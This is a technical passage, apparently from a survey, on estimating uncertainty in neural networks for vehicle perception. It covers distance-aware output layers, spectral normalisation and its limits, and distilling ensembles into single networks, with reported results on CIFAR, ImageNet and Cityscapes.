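In semantic segmentation every pixel has its own feature vector, but Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* that all pixel positions can share one set of Gaussians. Storing a separate set for each position would multiply the storage by the number of positions. They compared the average features of each class at widely separated positions and found that the features were similar within a class and differed between classes, as expected given that the final layer applies the same weights at every position. They therefore treat each pixel as a separate training example and store a single mean and covariance matrix per class. The method outputs two maps, one of density and one of softmax entropy.

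Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for every pixel, and compared it with softmax entropy, MC dropout with five passes and an ensemble of three networks. At most thresholds, DDU was better at marking wrong pixels as uncertain and right ones as certain. It took 264 ms per image on a workstation graphics card, slightly less than the plain softmax network's 275 ms. DDU does strictly more computation than that network, so the difference reflects the timing measurements more than the method. They also note that they had not tuned the competing methods for speed.

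The maps are perhaps more informative. Softmax entropy was high along the edges of objects, where a pixel may belong to either side. In one image the network mislabelled a large patch, and entropy was again high only around the patch's edges, while density was low across the whole patch. A vehicle would need the density signal. However, these photographs came from the same collection as the training images, and none of them tested the method in unfamiliar weather or places.

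## Do the hidden layers preserve distance?

A distance-aware output layer compares features, so it depends on the hidden layers to keep different inputs apart. Suppose a network separates pedestrians from cyclists by detecting wheels, and its features record nothing else. A deer in the road has no wheels, so it gets the same features as a pedestrian. A Gaussian process layer then places the deer among thousands of training pedestrians and gives it a low variance. This is called feature collapse. No output layer can repair it, because if $h(x)=h(x')$, any calculation on the features gives the same answer for both inputs.

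Ordinary training tends to cause collapse because the loss depends only on how well the network separates the known classes. Liu and colleagues describe how the network stretches its feature space along the few directions that separate those classes as the training loss approaches zero. Differences in other directions then contribute little to distance. Accuracy on familiar images doesn't drop, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem.

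One demonstration uses two crescent-shaped classes of 500 points each in a plane. Even with a Gaussian process output layer, a 12-layer network's uncertainty depended heavily on distance from the class boundary and was low in some places far from any training point. With spectral normalisation added to the hidden layers, the uncertainty closely resembled that of an exact Gaussian process fitted directly to the points. However, this network expands two coordinates into 128 features, whereas a camera network compresses millions of pixel values into far fewer features.

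### A limit on shrinking and stretching

The usual remedy limits how far the hidden layers can change the distance between any two inputs:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert,\qquad 0<L_1\le L_2$$

A function that satisfies both inequalities is bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound keeps distinct inputs apart, and the upper bound stops a little sensor noise from moving the features far.

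An ordinary layer has no lower limit, since its weights can multiply some direction by zero. A residual block is different because it adds its input to the output of a branch $g$, giving $f(x)=x+g(x)$. Suppose the branch has Lipschitz constant $c$, meaning that its outputs for two inputs are never further apart than $c$ times the distance between the inputs. The difference between two outputs of the whole block is

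$$f(x)-f(x')=(x-x')+\bigl(g(x)-g(x')\bigr)$$

The second term is at most $c$ times as long as the first. In the worst case it points the opposite way and cancels part of the first term. At the other extreme it points the same way and adds to it. Therefore

$$(1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le(1+c)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

With $c=0.5$, two inputs that are 10 apart produce outputs between 5 and 15 apart. At $c=1$ the lower limit is zero, and the branch $g(x)=-x$ reaches it because the block then outputs zero for every input.

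A network chains many blocks, so their limits multiply. With 16 blocks and $c=0.9$, the lower limit is $0.1^{16}=10^{-16}$ and the upper limit is $1.9^{16}$, or about 29,000. Two very different images could therefore have features that agree to about 16 decimal places, far more digits than a perception network calculates with, without violating the guarantee. To guarantee that 16 blocks keep at least half of every distance, $c$ would have to be about 0.04, and each block would then barely change its input. Liu and colleagues warn that very tight limits push a network towards copying its input, which leaves it little capacity to learn.

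The limits describe a worst case in which every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can. A trained network may preserve distance much better, but the theorem alone guarantees almost nothing, so the argument for these methods has to be based on measurements.

### How spectral normalisation works

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds an offset and applies a ReLU. The offset doesn't change the distance between two inputs, and the ReLU never increases it. The layer can therefore stretch a distance by at most the spectral norm of $W$ (its largest singular value), which is the greatest factor by which $W$ lengthens any vector. For a branch with several layers, the product of their spectral norms is an upper limit on $c$.

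Spectral normalisation estimates this number by power iteration. It starts with a random vector $v$ of length one and repeats

$$v\leftarrow\frac{W^\top Wv}{\lVert W^\top Wv\rVert},\qquad \hat\lambda=\lVert Wv\rVert$$

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the part along the direction with the largest value soon dominates. If a matrix stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, and $v$ starts halfway between the axes, the estimate $\hat\lambda$ is 2.236 at first, 2.984 after one round and 2.9998 after two. Liu and colleagues found one round per training step sufficient. The weights change only slightly between steps, so each step can start from the previous $v$. The estimate approaches the true spectral norm from below, so the true norm may slightly exceed the intended cap.

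After each training update, the method shrinks any matrix whose estimate exceeds a chosen cap, which also goes by the letter $c$:

$$W\leftarrow\frac{c}{\hat\lambda}\,W\quad\text{if }\hat\lambda>c$$

If a layer's estimated spectral norm is 3 and the cap is 0.9, spectral normalisation multiplies every weight in that layer by 0.3. The estimation and rescaling happen during training. The finished network has ordinary weight matrices, so spectral normalisation adds no processing time per camera frame.

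### The gradient penalty

DUQ, which measures distance to class centroids, uses a gradient penalty instead. The penalty adds a term to the training loss:

$$\lambda\bigl(\lVert\nabla_xF(x)\rVert-1\bigr)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_xF$ measures how strongly the output $F$ responds to small changes in the input. Training penalizes responses above or below 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

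The lower side is weak because the penalty controls the overall size of the response without requiring a response in every direction. For example, the function $F(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so its penalty is zero, yet it ignores $x_2$. The penalty also acts only at the inputs where training evaluates it.

The gradient penalty also requires more computation during training. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that the software has to differentiate through the gradient itself, which roughly doubles the work of backpropagation, the step that calculates how to change the weights. The extra computation grows with the number of images in a training batch, whereas spectral normalisation adds only about as much work as running the layers on one more image. However, the gradient penalty works with any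 architecture, while the lower limit from spectral normalisation needs residual blocks.

Liu and colleagues compared a gradient penalty with spectral normalisation, using the same Gaussian process output layer for both. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.777 with the gradient penalty, 0.846 with spectral normalisation and 0.835 with neither. The spreads are about 0.02, so the penalty did worse than no constraint, but the gain from spectral normalisation is too small to be sure of.

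### The caps that networks actually use

The derivation requires $c$ to be below 1. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Liu and colleagues set the cap on each weight matrix to 6. With $c=6$, the formula's lower limit is $1-6=-5$ times the original distance, which is no constraint because distances cannot be negative. A branch with two such layers could stretch distances by a factor of 36. They used a cap of 10 for a network that classifies bacterial DNA, but that network has no residual blocks, so the derivation does not apply to it.

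They chose these values because tighter caps on convolutional layers reduced accuracy, and they advise using the smallest cap that preserves it. They also note that the method controls a convolution's true spectral norm only imprecisely, so with a nominal cap of 6 the actual limit may be different.

Batch normalisation can also stretch distances. It divides each channel of a layer's output by that channel's standard deviation across the training batch, then multiplies by a learned number. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the learned number is 1, distances in that channel grow tenfold. Batch normalisation can undo spectral normalisation as well. Halving a convolution's weights halves the standard deviation of its output, so a batch normalisation layer directly after it restores the original scale. DUE, the variant of SNGP with inducing points, therefore applies spectral normalisation to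 the batch normalisation layers too.

Downsampling rules out the guarantee altogether. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove that no function from a larger number of dimensions to a smaller one can be bi-Lipschitz. A CIFAR photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and a typical network for it ends with 640 features. So at any image, there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the features almost unchanged. One can travel a fixed distance through image space in small steps, choosing a new such direction at each step. If the steps are small enough, the total change in the features can be as small as one likes. Liu and colleagues (2022) accept this and aim only for approximate preservation. They add that strict preservation would probably be undesirable anyway, since a classifier has to discard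 some detail.

### Coarse differences survive better than fine ones

Smith and colleagues offer another explanation for the good results of these methods. A downsampling layer is equivalent to an ordinary layer followed by the removal of regularly spaced pixels. If the layer keeps every second pixel, a row that alternates between white and black becomes solid white, identical to a row that was white to begin with. Broad patterns, such as the outline of a lorry against the sky, remain. The layer therefore preserves low spatial frequencies, but loses high ones or mixes them up with low ones.

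A residual block provably preserves distances between blurred versions of two images if $c$ is below 1 and the images differ mainly in low frequencies. For a whole network, the second condition must also hold at every intermediate layer. On CIFAR-10, it held for 66% of inputs, but at some intermediate layers it held for fewer than 20%.

The conclusion often held even when its conditions were not met. In every CIFAR-10 test, the branch moved the blurred images by less than the distance between them, so they could not collapse. This was true with a cap of 0.9, with a cap of 9 and without spectral normalisation. On handwritten digits, the first block passed the test for all inputs with a cap of 0.9, but for only 60% without spectral normalisation, with large variation between training runs. The test is lenient, however, since a branch that cancels 99% of the difference between two inputs still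 passes.

Collapse is also easy to produce on purpose. Smith and colleagues started from CIFAR-10 images and took random steps, removing from each step the part that would have changed the features most. The images moved a distance of 4.47, while the features moved 0.89 with a cap of 0.9 and 0.71 with a cap of 6. When only low-frequency changes were allowed, the features moved even less, 0.63 and 0.50, although the theory suggests that such changes should be the hardest to make without moving the features. Blurring the features between blocks removed this weakness but greatly reduced accuracy. A vehicle does not normally encounter images built this way, and natural images gave much better results, but the search shows that the trained networks do not preserve distance in general.

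### Does a stronger constraint give better uncertainty?

Smith and colleagues found that tighter caps made out-of-distribution detection worse on CIFAR-10, the opposite of what we would expect if these methods worked by preserving distance. The AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.869 with a cap of 0.9, 0.892 with a cap of 6 and 0.902 without spectral normalisation. The strictest cap also lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. For house numbers, the network without spectral normalisation again had the highest average AUROC, 0.956 against 0.935 with a cap of 0.9, but the results varied too much between runs to show which network was better.

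In the 2022 SNGP experiments, the constraint also added little on small photographs. With a Gaussian process layer on a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.960 with spectral normalisation and 0.964 without it, and for CIFAR-100 photographs it was 0.902 either way. The clearest benefit was on a language task, where the network had to recognise requests outside the 150 kinds it was trained to handle. Spectral normalisation raised the AUROC there from 0.941 to 0.969.

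Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint directly. They trained small networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then rotated the test digits from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. They scored error ranking, which they call calibration, across all the rotations, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The comparison included MIR, a method that trains the hidden layers to retain enough information to reconstruct the input. These are the correlations they report between regularisation strength and the score:

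| Method | Constraint on the hidden layers | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | Spectral normalisation | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | Reconstruction | 0.76 | 0.96 |

A stronger gradient penalty was associated with worse error ranking in DUQ, while stronger reconstruction training was associated with better ranking in MIR. The correlations for SNGP and DDU are harder to interpret because a smaller cap means a stronger constraint. A positive correlation means that loosening the constraint helped if it was calculated from the cap itself, but that tightening helped if it was calculated from strength, as the label suggests. Either way, SNGP and DDU show opposite effects, although both use spectral normalisation. Postels and colleagues conclude that only MIR shows a clear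 positive relationship.

This small experiment tests the theory under poor conditions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and the first hidden layer has 100 units, so the network cannot preserve all distances, whatever the cap. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so no method should be expected to flag it as a mistake. It would be rash to expect the exact correlations in a driving network, but they do show that an engineer can't assume a tighter constraint gives more reliable uncertainty.

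### Pixel distance is a poor guide to content

Even if the hidden layers preserved distance perfectly, pixel distance might be the wrong distance to preserve. In a 1920 by 1080 greyscale camera image with brightness values from 0 to 1, erasing a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 tall might change each of those pixels by 0.5, which moves the image a distance of $\sqrt{250\times0.5^2}\approx7.9$. Brightening the whole image by 0.05, which a driver might not notice, moves it by 72, about nine times as far. Postels and colleagues suspect that this mismatch between pixel distance and meaning explains why stronger distance constraints don't reliably help on images.

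Data augmentation teaches the network more directly which differences matter, by training it on altered copies of each image that keep the same label. Liu and colleagues tried this with AugMix, which mixes several random alterations. With a Gaussian process layer and no spectral normalisation, AugMix raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on house numbers from 0.964 to 0.978. Adding spectral normalisation gave 0.976. Augmentation requires someone to know in advance which alterations leave an image's meaning unchanged.

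Contrastive training also uses altered copies. It pulls the features of two versions of the same image together and pushes the features of different images apart, even when the images belong to the same class, so the network has to retain more than the class label. Contrastive training needs large batches, however, and Postels and colleagues judged it too demanding to extend to semantic segmentation.

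Reconstruction training, as in MIR, attaches a decoder that must rebuild the input image from the features. If the features recorded only the absence of wheels, the decoder could not reconstruct the deer. The decoder is needed only during training, so it adds no time per frame. But features can retain information without preserving distance. They might encode the deer's antlers as a tiny numerical difference, enough for a decoder to recover but too small to noticeably affect a Gaussian process. Postels and colleagues therefore advise against combining reconstruction training with output layers that rely on distances between features.

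Pretraining on a large general dataset may make it unnecessary to constrain most layers. In their language experiment, Liu and colleagues used BERT, a transformer pretrained on text, and applied spectral normalisation to just one layer near the output, with a cap of 0.95. They did not constrain the transformer layers because these already preserved distance well after pretraining, and they thought further constraints might do harm. This may not carry over to pretrained vision networks. Transformers have residual blocks, but their attention branches combine inputs using weights that depend on the inputs, so capping the weight matrices alone does not limit how much a branch can stretch distances.

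Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty, which Franchi and colleagues proposed in 2022 for tasks including semantic segmentation, drops the Lipschitz constraint. It learns prototypes in feature space and bases both the prediction and the uncertainty on how similar an input's features are to each prototype. The designer no longer needs to use residual blocks or tune a Lipschitz cap, but nothing in the architecture prevents the network from mapping the deer close to a pedestrian's prototype.

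## Can one network learn to imitate an ensemble?

A deep ensemble is slow in a vehicle because every member has to process every camera frame. Ensemble distillation avoids this by running the ensemble only during training. Engineers train an ensemble, called the teacher, then train a single network, called the student, to reproduce the ensemble's outputs, and they install only the student in the vehicle.

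In plain distillation the student copies the average. For each training image, the ensemble's averaged probabilities $\bar p$ are the target for the student's probabilities $q$. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $\bar p$ and is zero only when they match:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k \bar p_k\ln\frac{\bar p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose three networks give an object probabilities of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62 of being a pedestrian rather than a signpost, while three others give 0.95, 0.75 and 0.10. Both ensembles average 0.60, but the mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, is below 0.001 bits for the first and 0.45 bits for the second. A student trained to match the average gets the same target in both cases, 0.60 for pedestrian and 0.40 for signpost, so its training omits the epistemic uncertainty that would distinguish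 an unfamiliar object from an ambiguous one.

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, measured this loss with ensembles of 100 networks. On CIFAR-100, the plain student, which was trained to copy the ensemble's average prediction, had an error rate of 28.0%, compared with 30.4% for an ordinary network and 26.3% for the ensemble. But the student was slightly worse than the ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar images. Its AUROC for detecting photographs from LSUN, a collection of scene images, was 0.738, compared with 0.756 for the ordinary network and 0.884 for the ensemble.

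### A distribution over class probabilities

To keep the disagreement, the student has to predict how the members' outputs are spread as well as where they are centred. Malinin and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. If $\pi$ is one such list, its density is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi;\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_{c=1}^{K}\pi_c^{\alpha_c-1},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_{c=1}^{K}\alpha_c$$

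Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The average probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and the lists cluster more tightly around that average when the total $\alpha_0$ is larger. With parameters of 540 and 360, the probability of "pedestrian" averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.016, much like the three networks that agree. Parameters of 0.66 and 0.44 give the same average with a standard deviation of 0.34, close to the three that disagree.

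The student needs no extra outputs because it computes each Dirichlet parameter from an ordinary logit as $\alpha_c=e^{z_c}$. The mean of the distribution, $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, is then exactly the softmax. Adding the same positive constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but increases $\alpha_0$, which narrows the distribution. The student can therefore represent how much the ensemble members disagree by shifting all its logits together, without changing the mean prediction.

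Training treats the $M$ members' outputs $\pi^{(1)},\dots,\pi^{(M)}$ for an image as samples from the Dirichlet, and makes them as likely as possible. For one image the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0)+\sum_{c}\ln\Gamma(\alpha_c)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{c}(\alpha_c-1)\ln\pi_c^{(m)}$$

A network can also learn a Dirichlet output from labels alone, but here the ensemble provides examples of the spread. Once trained, the student splits its uncertainty in the same way as an ensemble:

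$$I=H\!\left[\frac{\alpha}{\alpha_0}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\bigl[H[\pi]\bigr]$$

The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the aleatoric part. Both have exact formulas, so the calculation needs no sampling. For parameters of 0.66 and 0.44, the epistemic part $I$ is 0.41 bits, close to the 0.45 bits of the ensemble that the network imitates.

On CIFAR-100 this student recovered much of what plain distillation lost. Its AUROC on LSUN was 0.838, and its expected calibration error was 0.049, compared with 0.082 for the plain student and 0.012 for the ensemble. Part of the remaining gap comes from the shape of the distribution. If half the members favour "truck" and half favour "bus" with moderate confidence, their outputs form two clusters, and a Dirichlet can't put separate peaks at both. Malinin and colleagues found that the student's distribution was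 too wide in such cases. On unfamiliar images its uncertainty was consistently higher than the ensemble's, which hurt calibration but did little harm to out-of-distribution detection.

### Too many classes, and a simpler target

The Dirichlet loss is hard to optimise. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, could not get it to start converging on ImageNet and traced the failure to low-probability classes. The loss contains $\ln\pi_c$, which becomes very large and negative as the probability $\pi_c$ approaches zero, so these classes produce large gradients.

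In one of their test cases, the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999 and spreads the remaining 0.0001 evenly over the other classes, while the untrained student has every $\alpha_c$ equal to 1. With 1,000 classes, the gradient is about 7.5 in size at the correct class's logit and about 8.6 at each of the 999 others. The wrong classes' gradients therefore add up to more than 1,000 times the correct class's. Training then concentrates on whether a class has a probability of one in a million or one in ten million. With the 19 classes of a typical driving dataset, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 44, so the imbalance also affects networks used in vehicles.

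Their remedy first summarises the ensemble as a single "proxy" Dirichlet, which has the ensemble's average $\hat\pi$ and an estimated total:

$$\beta_0=\frac{K-1}{2\sum_k\hat\pi_k\left(\ln\hat\pi_k-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\ln\pi_k^{(m)}\right)}$$

The bracket grows with disagreement. For the three networks that agree on the pedestrian, $\beta_0$ is about 900, and for the three that disagree it is 1.1. The target parameters are $\beta_k=\hat\pi_k\beta_0+1$, where the added 1 keeps the loss stable. The student then minimises the reverse KL divergence, which takes the average over the student's distribution instead of the teacher's. Up to a constant, it equals

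$$\beta_0\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Bigl[-\sum_k\hat\pi_k\ln\pi_k\Bigr]+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf 1)\bigr)$$

The left-hand term pulls the student towards the ensemble's average, and the right-hand term pulls it towards a flat distribution in which every list of probabilities is equally likely. When the members agree, $\beta_0$ is large and the student's distribution becomes narrow. The flat distribution has more influence when they disagree. With this loss, unlikely classes no longer dominate the gradient.

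With ten ResNet-50 networks as the teacher, the student trained successfully on ImageNet. On distorted photographs its expected calibration error was 0.045, the same as the ensemble's, compared with 0.059 for a plain student and 0.113 for an ordinary network. The student was worse than the ensemble at out-of-distribution detection. On ImageNet-O, a set chosen to be hard to recognise as unfamiliar, the ensemble's disagreement gave an AUROC of 0.627 and the student's gave 0.532. The proxy Dirichlet computed directly from the ensemble scored 0.629, so the student had failed to learn information that the proxy preserved.

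### Distillation for street scenes

In semantic segmentation, the student must predict an uncertainty for every pixel. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation*, used MC dropout as the teacher. They found the Dirichlet too unstable to train, so their student predicts a Gaussian distribution for each logit. They trained it with the loss used to learn aleatoric uncertainty, but replaced the true value with logits from the teacher's random passes. Another loss term trains the student on the true labels. At inference, the student runs once and then draws 50 samples of the logits, repeating only the softmax for each sample.

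On the CamVid driving scenes, 50 passes of the teacher took 1.6 seconds per image and the student took 0.078 seconds. The student's expected calibration error fell from 0.0038 to 0.0022. Its error ranking was slightly worse than the teacher's, but much better than that of a student trained only on the teacher's average.

Holder and Shafique (2021) distilled an ensemble of 25 segmentation networks into a student that predicts a separate uncertainty for every class at every pixel. The student was less accurate than the teacher, with a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 68.1% against 72.3%. mIoU is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

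Landgraf, Wursthorn and colleagues (2023), in *DUDES*, simplified the task by predicting one number per pixel. Their teacher has ten members, each a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network with a small ResNet-18 backbone, trained from different random starting weights. The student is the same network with a second output head. Its target $z_i$ at pixel $i$ is the standard deviation, across the ten members, of the probability of the predicted class. If the student predicts $q_i$, the uncertainty loss over $N$ pixels is

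$$L_U=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\ln(z_i+1)-\ln(q_i+1)\bigr)^2}$$

The logarithm penalizes underestimates slightly more than overestimates of the same size. If the teacher's value is 0.3, a prediction of 0.1 gives a difference of 0.167, while a prediction of 0.5 gives 0.143. This loss is added to the ordinary segmentation loss on the true labels, with no weighting to tune.

Landgraf and colleagues trained their networks on the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes from different cities, and tested them on its 500 validation images. The second head adds 257 parameters to a network of 12.3 million. On a desktop RTX 3090 graphics card, the student took 18.5 ms per image, compared with 18.3 ms for the network without the second head and 217.1 ms for the ten-member teacher.

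Averaged over the 19 classes, the student's uncertainty was 0.108 and the teacher's was 0.106. This difference of 0.002 understates the student's error because overestimates for some classes cancel underestimates for others. For a single class, the student's uncertainty typically differs from the teacher's by 0.015, or about 14% of the average uncertainty. The largest error is on bicycles, where the student's value is 0.150 and the teacher's is 0.108.

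Discarding the most uncertain pixels and scoring the rest is a better test of whether the uncertainty estimate is useful. With 70% of the pixels removed, mIoU on the remainder was 89.6% for the student and 92.5% for the teacher. With 80% removed, the student scored higher, at 99.2% against 95.9%. The student's ranking of pixels by uncertainty is therefore useful, though not identical to the teacher's.

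The student also had a higher mIoU than its teacher on the full images, 73.8% against 71.3%. Landgraf and colleagues attribute this to the student's ImageNet-pretrained starting weights, since the teacher's members started from random weights. A single pretrained network without distillation reached 73.7%, which supports that explanation. A randomly initialised student reached only 64.6% in the same 200 rounds of training, though it caught up after 800.

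The DUDES student learns to classify from ground-truth labels, so DUDES doesn't transfer the ensemble's class probabilities. In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision* (2025), Landgraf reports an expected calibration error of 0.025 for the student's softmax, 0.021 for the teacher and 0.019 for the pretrained network without the second head. A planner has to read the second head's output separately and needs a threshold for it, as with DDU's density.

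### Fog and rain

The thesis also tests DUDES on Cityscapes images with simulated fog and rain, without retraining. The uncertainty columns give the average over classes.

| Condition | Teacher mIoU | Student mIoU | Teacher uncertainty | Student uncertainty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear | 71.3% | 73.8% | 0.106 | 0.108 |
| Light fog | 64.2% | 67.4% | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| Medium fog | 57.6% | 60.5% | 0.141 | 0.128 |
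| Thick fog | 46.7% | 49.3% | 0.162 | 0.143 |
| Light rain | 47.7% | 48.3% | 0.132 | 0.123 |
| Medium rain | 40.6% | 42.2% | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| Heavy rain | 34.9% | 36.1% | 0.162 | 0.140 |

In thick fog the ensemble's uncertainty rose by 0.056 and the student's by 0.035, about 60% as much, although both lost about 24 percentage points of mIoU. The gap is similar in heavy rain. The student's slightly better segmentation can't explain the gap, because the student was also better on clear images, where the uncertainties matched. A threshold chosen in clear weather would therefore tend to raise fewer warnings in such weather with the student than with the ensemble. These averages don't show whether the student was still more uncertain where it was wrong.

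### Teachers agree on their own training images

The shortfall most likely arises because the student learns from the ensemble's own training images, on which the members disagree least. Modern networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so by the end of training every member gives the correct label a probability near 1, leaving the student almost no disagreement to copy. Its training includes no examples of how the members respond to unusual scenes, such as an overturned lorry or a snowstorm.

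Malinin and colleagues saw the effect in a toy problem with three spiral-shaped classes in a plane. Near the data, the student reproduced both kinds of uncertainty. Farther away, where the 100 ensemble members disagreed, the student's epistemic uncertainty was wrongly low in some areas. Englesson and Azizpour (2019), in *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, found a similar pattern with plain distillation. Their CIFAR-10 student performed about as well as its ensemble on familiar images, but was more overconfident than the ensemble on images of house numbers.

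A distilled student can be much worse calibrated than the ensemble it imitates. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*, distilled an ensemble of four networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested the students on distorted photographs. The ensemble's expected calibration error was 0.114. A plain student's was 0.341, and a student trained with the proxy Dirichlet did no better, at 0.350. The students' accuracy was only two or three percentage points below the ensemble's, so an accuracy test would have revealed little of the loss in calibration.

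This seems to contradict Ryabinin and colleagues, whose student matched its ensemble on distorted ImageNet photographs. ImageNet is probably too large and varied for a ResNet-50 to fit perfectly, so their teachers still disagreed on the training images. They also had ten teachers instead of four, and Nam and colleagues note that the proxy's parameters become inaccurate when the ensemble has few members. For a driving network, measuring the ensemble's disagreement on its own training images before distillation would be worthwhile, because a better loss function won't help if there is hardly any disagreement.

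### Showing the student where the teachers disagree

The simplest remedy is to alter the training images and rerun the teacher on them. Distillation often reuses the teacher's prediction for the original image when the student trains on a cropped or mirrored copy. Englesson and Azizpour ran the teacher on the altered copy instead, which noticeably reduced the student's overconfidence on images of house numbers.

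Shen and colleagues trained the student on images with random changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, which the teacher had not seen in training. On CamVid, this cut the student's expected calibration error from 0.0046 to 0.0029. Training the teacher with the same changes did not improve its own calibration, so the benefit came from the teacher's predictions on unfamiliar colours. When they moved both networks from CamVid to Cityscapes, the student did better than its MC dropout teacher on every measure, though both performed poorly. DUDES used the same scaling, cropping and flipping for teacher and student. Landgraf suggests that extra alterations or held-out images could close its gap in fog and rain.

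Nam and colleagues search for useful alterations instead of choosing them at random. During training, their student has several versions that share most of their weights. For each image, the method finds a small change to the pixels that increases disagreement between the teachers and reduces it between the student's versions. The student therefore trains on images where its versions disagree too little compared with the teachers. Averaging the versions at the end leaves one ordinary network. On distorted CIFAR-100 images, the method lowered the expected calibration error from 0.341 to 0.208, still nearly twice the ensemble's 0.114. Training took 5.3 hours, compared with 1.6 for plain distillation, while the time per image stayed the same.

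Extra images from other datasets can also help, and they need no labels because the ensemble supplies the targets. Malinin and colleagues added CIFAR-10 images when distilling their CIFAR-100 ensemble, which raised the Dirichlet student's AUROC for detecting LSUN images from 0.838 to 0.865. This method suits driving well because vehicle fleets record far more footage than anyone can label. But it doesn't always work. For a student trained on TinyImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, adding CIFAR-10 images lowered the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 0.767 to 0.753.

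*Self-Distribution Distillation* (Fathullah and Gales, 2022) does without a separate teacher. It multiplies the features entering a network's last layer by random noise, several times for each training image. The resulting predictions act as a small ensemble, and the same layer without noise learns to predict a Dirichlet distribution that matches them. The noise ensures that these predictions differ somewhat even on images the network has fitted perfectly. The finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

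On CIFAR-100 without data augmentation, self-distillation reduced the expected calibration error from 0.120 to 0.025, while an ensemble of five networks had an error of 0.014. When house numbers were the unfamiliar images to detect, the self-distilled network's best AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.818 for an ordinary network and 0.872 for the ensemble. The part of its uncertainty labelled aleatoric gave that score, while the part labelled epistemic gave 0.812, so the labels are a poor guide to which part is better for detecting unfamiliar objects. Like the distance-aware output layers, self-distillation relies on the features of a single trained network.

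Fathullah and Gales then distilled an ensemble of five self-distilled networks into one. Ordinary distribution distillation had not been possible with their architecture because the ensemble members were too confident on the training images. The self-distilled members were less confident, and using the new student's epistemic uncertainty to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.876.

Recent work mostly looks for better ways to represent the disagreement among ensemble members. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) trains the student to predict a lower and upper probability for each class, and reports out-of-distribution detection as good as or better than several existing methods. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (Park, Lee and Shin, 2025) attributes part of the lost uncertainty to the student's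 size, because smaller networks tend to vary less. It treats each ensemble member as a random draw from a Gaussian process, trains the student to reproduce that process, and reports that this also works well under distribution shift.

A better representation can't supply disagreement that the teacher lacks. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) applied the proxy Dirichlet to computer-network traffic with 100 classes, using an ensemble whose members disagreed little. With a detection score computed from the logits, the resulting student was the worst of those tested at recognising unknown traffic. The study covers one dataset and offers little direct evidence about cameras, but it found the teacher's advantage in its internal features rather than its logits, and a student trained only to match outputs is not directly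 trained to copy those features.

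## Can weight uncertainty be computed without sampling?

Variance propagation uses a formula to compute how uncertainty about a network's own weights spreads to its output. It needs no teacher networks, unlike ensemble distillation, which gets its uncertainty from the disagreement among them.

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Practical versions mostly use a Gaussian, so they store a mean and a variance for every weight. A large variance means the training data did not determine that weight well. Variational learning trains the means and variances together. The Laplace approximation, which SNGP uses in its output layer, adds variances to a trained network. MC dropout stores no variances because the dropout rate sets the amount of noise.

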